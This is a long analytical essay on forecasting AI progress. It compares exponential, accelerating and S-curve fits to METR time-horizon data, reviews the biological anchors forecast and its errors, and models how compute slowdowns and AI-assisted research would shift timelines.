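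The dates for month-long tasks seem late, since the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 is only 3.8 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. The reanalysis probably counts a month as about 730 clock hours. With a 730-hour month, the linear curve, traced back from September 2028 at its doubling time of 4.3 months, gives a horizon of about 3.6 hours in December 2025. A 167-hour month would give 50 minutes, far below what METR had already measured. For November 2026, the curve with a 730-hour month gives 21 hours, while METR measured about 40. This gap slightly favours the accelerating curves, but METR's usual error for a single horizon is a factor of two, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

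### What METR's staff replied

A METR researcher pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while the reanalysis had used only the newer release. The researcher expected that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The author then refitted all four curves to the full data, and their scores were even closer together. But all four fit poorly around a change of pace just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. So the older data did not rule out any of the curves, but they suggested that no single smooth curve describes the whole period.

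The disagreement about 80% horizons was sharper. The reanalysis concluded that METR's were about ten times too long, because "80% success" is ambiguous. It can mean 80% success on tasks of average difficulty for their length, or an average success rate of 80% over all tasks of that length. Suppose an AI would succeed 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, but that it succeeds 95% of the time on half of real one-hour tasks and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is then 70%, so its 80% horizon is an hour by the first definition and less than an hour by the second. The second definition is the relevant one for someone about to give the AI a task. For Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

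METR's researcher answered that METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so its figure is already closer to the average over all tasks. The author withdrew the claim that METR measures success on tasks of average difficulty, but still doubted that METR's figure was a true average. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model that also averages over all tasks. For recent leading models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates, because the reanalysis counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible, but the 80% horizons estimated for similar models still range from about an eighth of METR's figure to twice it.

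Measuring success as the average over all tasks, instead of on tasks of average difficulty, delays the forecast date for month-long tasks at 80% success by 20 months on the linear curve but only 11 on the quadratic. Doublings get shorter on the quadratic, so an AI makes up the same shortfall sooner.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Eli Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that he gave a probability of about 90% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling is easier than the one before. In the model that accompanied AI 2027, he had given it 45%, with another 45% on exponential growth and 10% on slower growth. He measures growth against the logarithm of effective compute rather than time, so a surge in investment can bring doublings closer together in time without counting as faster-than-exponential growth.

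Lifland's main argument is that time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI is eventually to beat the best people at practically every task of any length. Such an AI's success rate should stay high however long the task is, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. He thinks the change to faster growth is more likely to be gradual than sudden.

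He also argues that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. An AI has to learn many separate pieces of knowledge to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks. Going from 100-year to 500-year tasks mostly requires getting better at skills it already has, such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Getting better at any of these helps at many points within the same task.

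AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a difficulty with the first argument. METR times only the people who succeed, so if one person in 10,000 can do a task, and does it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that succeeded at such tasks 30% of the time would have a horizon below one hour on them, despite being far better at them than almost everyone. Lifland agreed that the definition has such odd consequences. He prefers to imagine a typical worker who always finishes eventually, but METR's data do not measure that.

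It is also unclear from the argument when the acceleration should become visible. Lifland expects an AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as the AI gets better at long tasks, but he thought this was perhaps not happening yet. Opus 4.6 has a shallow success curve, but partly because it fails some very easy tasks, which has nothing to do with its skill at long ones.

### How AI 2027's model used it

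In its faster-than-exponential cases, AI 2027's original timeline model made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it takes r times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

T + rT + r²T + … = T ÷ (1 − r)

With T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The next table shows how strongly the forecast depends on r. It uses a starting horizon of 12 hours, a first doubling time of 4.4 months and, for simplicity, steady growth in effective compute.

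| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 167-hour task | Months to a 125-year project (250,000 hours) | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 17 | 63 | never |
| 1% | 16 | 59 | 440 |
| 8% | 15 | 38 | 55 |
| 10% | 14 | 34 | 44 |

The dates in all four rows fall within about two months of each other for the nearer threshold, but differ by more than two years for the distant one. With 8% shortening, the horizon becomes infinite before the exponential reaches 125 years. A forecaster who cares only about month-long tasks can mostly ignore this dispute.

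In 2025 a computational physicist worked through the model's code and published a long critique. One objection was that the formula does not contain the starting horizon, so AIs that could do only a few nanoseconds of work would still reach an infinite horizon on the same date. The model also treated the 10% as certain, and it matched past horizons badly when the critic ran it backwards. The critic then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

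The AI Futures forecasters accepted part of this. They traced much of the mismatch with past data to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. All their corrections together shifted Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for continuing acceleration. But they kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight, because they had never based it mainly on the data.

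They answered the nanosecond objection by saying that how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. This keeps the formula usable, but forecasters then need to know how doubling times change with the horizon, including at horizons no AI has reached. Lifland estimated this by writing down how difficult he thought various jumps would be, without first working out what his answers implied for the date. He also gave some weight to matching past data, and he told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

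Lifland's argument about long tasks is a claim about how a task's difficulty relates to the time it takes humans, and METR's data only cover tasks of up to 30 hours. If difficulty levels off above that, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could rise quickly while the AIs' underlying ability keeps improving at the same pace. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could stall for a while even though the AIs are still improving.

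### One bend or a steady acceleration

The slope of even a simple exponential depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's estimates for two periods. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled every 196 days, with a 95% interval from 162 to 223. From 2023 onwards it doubled every 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. The intervals do not quite overlap even though the longer period includes the shorter one, and that is a good sign that the pace changed.

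Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, AIs would reach a 250,000-hour project in the autumn of 2033 at the slower rate and in the spring of 2031 at the faster one. The paper uses the faster rate because it covers the years in which people have applied leading AIs to research. That is reasonable for a study of how AI speeds up research, but the choice is based on the study's purpose, not on how well the rate fits the data.

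The change of pace may be a single bend, with steady exponential growth before and after it. According to the Bayesian reanalysis, a line with a break around OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, looks better on METR's original chart than one straight line. The reanalysis did not fit such a line, because the newer data start at roughly that point. The faster pace may also be temporary, with growth slowing again once developers have used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning. Or the bend may be the most visible part of a continuing acceleration. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, models reach the 250,000-hour project in the spring of 2029, more than four years earlier than at the slowest of these rates.

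The bend seems to reflect faster growth in ability itself, not only METR's choice of scale. The scale was a possible explanation because the models of 2023 and 2024 were passing through or near the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them into hours, the points fell almost exactly where METR's had been.

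Forecasters usually choose the starting date after they have seen the chart. If they look for the point where progress sped up and fit a line from there, they will get a close fit and a short doubling time, but the reported uncertainty won't account for how they chose the date. A more realistic range would include the results from several starting dates.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

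METR had also considered an S-curve and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, lay far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The difference comes partly from how each group measured error. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizons themselves. On that scale, missing a two-hour horizon by half an hour counts far more than missing a two-second horizon by a factor of ten, so the last few models determine nearly all of the fit. Their S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair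 because METR's curve wasn't fitted to minimise that error.

No choice of error measure would solve the deeper problem, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, set out for S-curves in general. They write the growth of a quantity y as

y' = k·H(y)·y

Here y' is how fast y grows, and k is its early growth rate. H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y approaches its ceiling, L. While H is close to 1, the equation is approximately y' = k·y, and y grows exponentially. Early data can therefore give a good estimate of k. The ceiling appears only in H and hardly affects y until H falls noticeably below 1.

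In the most familiar S-curve, the logistic curve, H = 1 − y/L. Growth then slows from the start, and three perfect measurements would be enough to work out the whole curve, but real measurements contain errors. When y is at a tenth of its ceiling, the growth rate is only 10% lower than it was at the start. The Bayesian reanalysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, so a slowdown of that size would not stand out. A doubling time that starts at 4.3 months reaches 5.1 when y is at about a sixth of the ceiling, and by then fewer than three doublings remain.

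There is also no particular reason to think that damping begins at once. Sandberg and colleagues give this alternative:

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The second expression stays above 1 while y is below L/2, so H is exactly 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Damping starts only when y passes half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 100, 1,000 and a million hours are therefore identical up to 50 hours, and no measurements below that level, however many or precise, could tell them apart.

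METR's best measured horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours. If AI were following the curve with the 100-hour ceiling, and the horizon were doubling every 3.6 months, the data would show no sign of the ceiling until about five weeks later, when only one doubling remained.

A forecaster can get a definite ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to early data, but the precision comes from assuming that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated infection that spreads through a small group and a much larger one. They chose two versions in which the groups differed in immunity and incubation period. The two versions had the same case counts for 18 days, then diverged widely. The early cases came almost entirely from the small group, so they gave no information about how the infection would spread in the large one.

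Outside knowledge helps in estimating a curve's ceiling. In another simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they were given its true value. But this test was easy, because the curve really was logistic and the range of ceilings they considered beforehand, 0 to 2, was centred on the right answer. They also warn that a single set of five measurements would leave far more uncertainty than the averages suggest.

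### The pull towards a ceiling that is low and near

People have been forecasting with S-curves for decades, and Sandberg and colleagues describe two areas where it went badly. One is oil production. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, many of them by fitting an S-curve to the rise in production, but production kept growing. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a peak eventually, since oil is finite, but that wasn't enough to tell them when it would come.

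In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper fitted a model to the worldwide spread of COVID-19 and predicted a peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times the predicted figure. Later waves account for some of the error, because the model assumed a single outbreak. S-curves had fitted the Chinese outbreaks well, but those fits were made when the slowdown was already in the data.

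These are selected cases, not a systematic count, but they went wrong in the same direction, and simulations reproduce the error. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so these fits also put the ceiling at about twice the level on the forecast date.

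One reason for this bias is that a logistic curve can fall below its early exponential but never rise above it. If the latest measurement is low, the best fit has a ceiling not far above it, whereas a high measurement can only push the fitted ceiling further away. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true one, unless there is reason to think that growth begins to slow very early. According to a published rule of thumb, logistic forecasts become reliable once y passes a third of the ceiling, but forecasters can apply this rule only if they already know the ceiling from another source.

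The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted shows the same bias. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point and had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of less than five hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as their paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

They also fitted a more detailed model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The inflection point was November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, but METR's November figures don't show this levelling.

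Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to produce a reliable forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility, because their data were compatible with a plateau. They also proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can look exponential before it flattens. In their simplified version, however, percentage growth is fastest at the start and drops as each component levels off, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster over time. Their fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because its reasoning component applies only to reasoning models, the first of which appeared in 2024. If growth does work this way, it stays exponential only as long as new components replace those that have levelled off, and Ge and colleagues say they can't tell from the data whether that will happen.

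### What a close fit is evidence for

A close fit supports one curve over another only if the other would have fitted worse. METR's original exponential had an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. An S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would have fitted just as well, so the high R² is not evidence against a plateau at that level. Continued growth does rule out low ceilings, such as five hours. A 40-hour horizon eliminates every ceiling below 40 hours and, if growth has not slowed, makes ceilings slightly above that unlikely. It does not yet test a forecast that AI will stall at 2,000 hours.

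A fitted S-curve is equally weak evidence for a plateau. Logistic fits tend to produce a nearby ceiling whether or not one exists, so finding one should hardly change a forecaster's mind. A fitted acceleration is also weak evidence, since a single bend in 2024 would also make a quadratic fit well. Forecasters have to base the probabilities for these curves mainly on what has been driving the growth and how long it can go on, rather than on how well each curve fits.

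New measurements will eventually distinguish between the curves, but not quickly. If the horizon has been doubling every 4.3 months and progress stops completely, it will take another 4.3 months for the horizon to fall a factor of two below the trend. That gap is no more than METR's usual error for a single model. If growth instead slows to half its former rate, the gap takes nearly nine months to reach the same size.

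## Forecasting from the causes of progress

If several curves fit the data, a forecaster can instead model how money, chips, researchers and ideas produce the growth. Such a model improves on extrapolating the trend only when people can predict the inputs and their effects better than they can predict the trend.

### Why trends last and why they break

A long trend usually has many causes, and when one stops contributing, people look for another. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extended a graph of computing power and expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Moravec had reasons to expect the trend to last, but he didn't need to know what a 2008 chip would look like to make his forecast.

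AI has trends of this kind too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, finds that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. It also attributes gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small improvements and less to breakthroughs. A trend like that doesn't depend on any single improvement, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest that such trends often persist. A causal model, by contrast, includes only the causes its author has thought of, so one written in 2023 around ever larger training runs would have left out reasoning models.

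The opposing argument is that a trend can last only as long as its causes do. Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph of Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, stayed on the same course for decades after AI matched humans. Yudkowsky asked why the trend wouldn't change course once AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that faster research was what would keep the trend on course. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because human researchers had produced the trend and he saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once AIs did the research.

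Kurzweil's answer has some merit, since a trend can stay steady because the effort behind it is growing. But such a trend lasts only while the effort keeps growing, so a forecaster has to know something about the effort.

### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from its causes is Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. It forecast "transformative AI", which Cotra defined to AXRP (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The model looks for the year when the compute that someone can afford for one training run reaches the compute required:

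affordable compute = spending × compute per dollar

required compute = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ algorithmic progress since 2020

Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would require, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Some of her anchors started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Epoch AI's guide to the report explains that she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

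Yudkowsky objected that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a trend that anyone can extrapolate. Ignorance about either of the others is enough to make the forecast unreliable, and he thought the biological anchors did nothing to reduce it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year when computers first get 20 watts. In his view, brains and AIs use calculations as differently as they use energy, so comparing their calculations is no more informative than comparing their wattage.

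He also argued that the estimated requirement was more likely to be too high than too low, because it was based on today's methods and knowledge mostly accumulates. A wide interval doesn't correct this if it is centred too high.

### What went wrong with it

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and compute per dollar were close, but that algorithmic progress was about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% she expected. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold in her model. At constant rates, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly what the model required, takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

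The 30% came mainly from one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, which they couldn't do for transformative AI. On a log scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold. The rest is the gap between the paper's own estimate and threefold. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

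Yudkowsky was right that ignorance about algorithms could make the forecast badly wrong, and right about the direction of the error. He was less right about the reason, because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculations irrelevant, and in Alexander's view none had appeared by early 2026. The anchors, which he criticized most, also mattered surprisingly little. Removing all but the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

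This is only a partial test, because transformative AI has not arrived and nobody knows how much compute it takes. In 2025 John Crox put updated growth rates into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and got AGI in 2030. That is what the model would have forecast with better inputs, but the date could still be wrong.

For hedging, the more serious failure was that the distribution was too narrow. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. It had a broad distribution for the compute requirement but, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out, single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The wide spread over anchors made the forecast look cautious, even though the parameter that caused the error had no spread.

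### Later revisions of the model

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. The first reason she gives in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* is that she had changed her target. She had come to think that automating most of AI research would be transformative enough, even without automating the rest of science. She also admitted that, although her model had a causal structure, its inputs were simple trendlines that she had extrapolated without much thought. She suggested modelling how investment in research produces progress, so that a forecast could respond to changes in investment.

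Davidson's 2023 model included AI's contribution to its own improvement, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox's corrections then brought it forward another 13 years, so adding the missing mechanism and correcting the wrong numbers changed the median by similar amounts.

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that developers had been training models with too many parameters on too little text, and that a better balance gave better performance for the same compute. This pushed AGI further away in Cotra's model, because she had fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, and each parameter now needed more text. Commenters on her update worked out that the direction of the change depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. The finding raises the compute needed for AGI if AGI requires a network of a certain size, but lowers it if AGI requires a certain level of performance.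 A range around the number of parameters would not have covered this uncertainty, because the doubt is about whether to hold that number fixed at all.

### Deriving time horizon growth from compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how growth in METR's time horizon depends on compute, without estimating what AGI would require.

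Let Y be the 50% time horizon, C the compute for training, and A the efficiency of algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute. The time horizon is some function of effective compute. Write g for a quantity's yearly growth rate in natural logarithms. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

The next step explains g(A). Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which take compute of their own, E. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

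g(A) = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments speed up progress, to an extent set by λ. The A^β underneath means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Suppose E keeps growing at a steady rate. If A lags behind, the fraction rises and algorithms improve faster. If A gets ahead, the fraction falls and they improve more slowly. Growth therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same pace, which means that

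g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

At recent rates of compute growth, half of any departure from this steady rate disappears within months.

If developers also keep splitting their research compute, R, between training and experiments in the same proportions, then C and E both grow as fast as R. Putting the pieces together gives

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

What remains is whether γ stays constant. Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which the equation allows only if γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The forecasting rule is

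future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Nobody needs to know γ, λ or β to use this rule, because the observed ratio already contains them.

The weak point is the assumption that only compute limits research. Many things grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, including the number of researchers, so the same data could also fit an explanation in which researchers mattered most. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation, with rough estimates for OpenAI and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, a difference they consider small.

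The speed-up since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the rule. The natural logarithm of time horizons used to grow by about 1.2 a year and now grows by about 2.3. Unless the growth rate of research compute also nearly doubled, the ratio that the rule treats as fixed has changed.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

A better way to check γ is to vary compute while holding algorithms fixed. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. If γ is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line with the same slope in both families.

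A single slope fitted the 30 data points closely, with an R² of 0.906, when each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. The slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which leaves the largest model short of data for its size. Correcting for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have achieved the same accuracy in predicting text raised the R² to 0.949.

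This is decent evidence that the relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured Llama's on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally does. The test also covers only the link from training compute to time horizon. It doesn't cover the assumption that makes the projected delays so long, which is that algorithms improve more slowly when compute for experiments grows more slowly.

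A curve that bends downwards fits the points slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. If the bend is real, each further increase in compute extends the horizon by less, and a compute slowdown causes a longer delay. In the scenario described next, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

### How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, as the press reported them in September 2025. In these forecasts, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month time horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the plain trend suggests. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

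The slowdown delays the 80% horizon more because that horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth to one month falls in the slow period. The delay is also longer for more distant thresholds, for the same reason. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt extended a doubling time of 170 days and found that month-long tasks at 80% success were four years away. He didn't trust the result much, partly because he expected compute growth to be slowing by then.

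Faster recent progress changes which thresholds a slowdown would delay. On METR's November 2026 figures, the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, so it would pass a 167-hour working month in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown begins. A 250,000-hour project is 12.6 doublings away, and at that pace the horizon would reach it around August 2030. But 8.7 of those doublings would remain at the start of 2028, so if the pace halved then, the date would move to about March 2033. A forecaster who is confident that compute growth will slow in 2028 therefore has no reason to change a forecast for month-long tasks.

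### What happens when investment stops growing

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. If investment stays large but stops growing, how much longer does a given gain in effective compute take?

If algorithms go on improving threefold a year regardless, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year. The time needed for a fixed gain is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor, so it lengthens by

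ln(11.25) ÷ ln(4.5) = 1.6

If algorithmic progress depends on compute, as in Whitfill's model, it slows too. Physical compute used to grow 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5) and now grows 1.5-fold, so its logarithmic growth rate is 31% of what it was. The growth rate of algorithms falls in the same proportion, from threefold a year to 1.4-fold. Any given gain in effective compute then takes 3.3 times as long (ln(3.75) ÷ ln(1.5)).

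In an intermediate case, algorithmic progress depends on both compute and researchers, with weights of about one third and two thirds, taken from Whitfill and colleagues' appendix. This case assumes that companies keep hiring at their past rate.

| Assumption | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 3× | 11.25× | 1.9 years |
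| Investment flat, algorithms unaffected | 3× | 4.5× | 3.1 years |
| Investment flat, staff still growing | 1.9× | 2.9× | 4.3 years |
| Investment flat, algorithms depend on compute alone | 1.4× | 2.1× | 6.2 years |

The last three rows describe the same event and differ only in what improves algorithms, but the wait is twice as long in the last row as in the first of the three. The hiring rate in the intermediate case is probably too high, because a company that stops increasing its spending on chips is unlikely to keep expanding its staff by 60% a year.

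The yearly factors are also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms have recently improved sixfold a year. If that is right, and algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, flat investment would make the wait only 1.4 times as long.

### Limits on money, chips, power and data

Investment cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, an industry that started at $500 billion a year would be spending about $120 trillion a year after six years, which is roughly what the whole world produces. So growth in investment must slow sharply well before then, unless AI itself makes the economy much larger. This arithmetic gives only a latest date for the slowdown, which could start sooner. OpenAI's forecasts from 2025 had it starting around 2028, and 80,000 Hours expects it around 2030.

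The latest figures for chips show no slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the compute shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, had doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. One supplier's best quarter doesn't represent the whole industry, and a company can grow by taking business from others. But Broadcom's growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that chip supply was already holding AI back in the autumn of 2026. By August, one of the AI Futures forecasters had also become more optimistic about spending on data centres than when the group last updated its inputs, the previous December.

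The evidence on power is weaker. Genewein and colleagues think that investment in energy and gigawatt-scale data centres makes it credible that present growth will last until the end of the decade. They consider it about as possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. Power plants and large data centres take years to build, so forecasters get some warning. If a company hasn't started on a site for 2029, it probably won't have one ready by then.

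Limits on data have been the hardest to predict. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update cited an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text were available for training. Cotra's report had put the median requirement at 22 trillion. Two years after the update, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Developers can now also train models on data the models generate by attempting tasks, and Genewein and colleagues expect this may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. Eli Lifland is less sure. The AI Futures Project models progress on data as keeping pace with progress on algorithms, and he guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast a little later.

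### When AI speeds up AI research

All these limits make AGI arrive later than the trend suggests. It could arrive sooner mainly through AI doing a growing share of AI research.

The AI Futures Model represents this as a loop. Engineers and AI agents supply coding labour. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gains from each one. This research improves algorithms, though each improvement takes more effort than the last. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and at research.

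Two changes the group made in August 2026 show how much the forecast depends on the model's details. The model now simulates the leading company's training runs, since a company has to train an AI with its improved algorithms before it can benefit from them. This delay lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. The group also dropped an approximation that treated today's pace of progress as what humans would achieve without AI. AI already contributes to that pace, so adding its help on top counted part of it twice and made the forecast too early. Anyone who starts with the latest doubling time and then shortens it because AI helps researchers risks the same mistake.

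AI can speed up coding a great deal without speeding up progress by nearly as much. METR (2026) uses a simple formula for the step from coding to research:

research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the share of researchers' time spent coding. If AI makes coding u times faster and doesn't help with anything else, researchers' output rises by a factor of u^s. For example, if coding becomes four times faster and researchers spend half their time on it, their output doubles. But research also needs compute for experiments. If researchers have a weight of about two thirds, doubling their output raises total research input by a factor of only 1.6. Algorithms then improve 1.6 times as fast, while hardware and investment grow as before. With Genewein and colleagues' factors, effective compute grows about 27% faster.

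This result is probably too low. METR calls it pessimistic to assume that AI gives no help outside coding, and making each researcher faster probably helps more than hiring extra researchers, who have to coordinate. The result falls just below the range METR thought plausible for Anthropic in October 2026, which was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, it shows why a survey in which engineers report working four times faster isn't evidence of fourfold progress.

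### Whether the feedback would sustain itself

In these models, a single burst of help from AI speeds up progress only temporarily. As algorithms get better, further improvements get harder, and growth falls back towards its old rate. For progress to keep accelerating, better algorithms must increase the supply of AI research faster than ideas become harder to find.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* expresses this as one number, r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research, and the amount it can do is proportional to the quality of the software, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

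Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and five doublings take about four times as long as the first. If r is 3.6, five doublings take 2.3 times as long as the first, and if r is 0.4, they take 99 times as long. If the first doubling took two months, all five would take about five months at the high end of the range and more than 16 years at the low end.

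The estimates in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix suggest a low r. They put λ/β at 0.95, and researchers account for about two thirds of the research input. If AI replaced the researchers but compute stayed fixed, the equivalent of r would be 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and progress would slow down. Forethought also allows for shortages of compute but adds that AI researchers would become more skilled as well as more numerous. A forecaster's answer depends largely on how much skill can substitute for experiments. A commenter on Cotra's update doubted that it can substitute for many of them, because recent advances on benchmarks had come from fairly simple methods combined with enormous compute. On that view, replacing the human researchers would not reduce the time needed on the same computers.

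Forecasters asked about this were doubtful too. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. They asked for the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. They then asked both groups to suppose that AI was outdoing human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. With so few people the exact figures mean little, but most of the disagreement seems to have been about whether AI would become that capable. Neither group thought a threefold acceleration was likely even if it did.

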